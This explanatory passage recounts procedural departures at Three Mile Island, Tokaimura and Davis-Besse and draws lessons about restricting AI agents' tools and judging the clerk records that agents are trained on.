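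Operators at Three Mile Island also departed from a procedure in a way that did harm. The procedure required them to close a backup valve if the pipe leading from the relief valve became hotter than about 130°F. The relief valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, and the pipe had often been at 180°F or more, but operators had left the backup valve open. On the morning of the accident, the leak therefore gave them a familiar explanation for a high temperature reading. If they had followed the procedure in the preceding weeks, the backup valve would have been closed, and the reactor could not have drained through the relief valve.

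A clearer example is the September 1999 accident at a nuclear fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers were dissolving uranium that was more highly enriched than the factory's usual product. Too much of it in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction, so the limit was 2.4 kilograms at a time. The approved process also used equipment whose narrow shape made a chain reaction very unlikely. To save time, the workers poured about 16 kilograms from steel buckets into a wide tank. This started a chain reaction that continued on and off for about 20 hours, and two of the three workers died from the radiation.

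The hazard was on the list at Tokaimura, and the limit was sound. But the company had already replaced part of the approved process with buckets, without the regulator's permission. The workers, who had little training in why the limit existed, then took another shortcut. The physical protection also depended on people using the right equipment. If the only tank within reach had been a narrow one, the workers would have been much safer even if they had completely misunderstood the physics. Restricting an agent's tools can protect in the same way, provided that the firm doesn't also leave an unrestricted tool within reach, such as a browser logged in to the bank.

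Some departures from procedure end well by luck, and they rarely appear in accident statistics. In June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all water to its steam generators, partly because an operator had pressed the wrong buttons. As a last resort, the emergency procedure called for injecting water directly into the reactor loop and letting it out through the relief valve. This would have spilled radioactive water into the containment building and kept the plant shut for a long time. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the normal supply to return soon. Crew members ran to the equipment, opened valves and restarted pumps by hand, and restored the water in time. The NRC estimated that if they had not intervened, the water could have begun to fall below the top of the core after 37 minutes.

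The crew saved the plant with improvised repairs, but delaying the last resort could have ruined it if the repairs had taken longer. A firm that checks its clerks' past payments before training an agent on them should therefore judge each departure from procedure by what the clerk knew at the time, even if nothing went wrong afterward.
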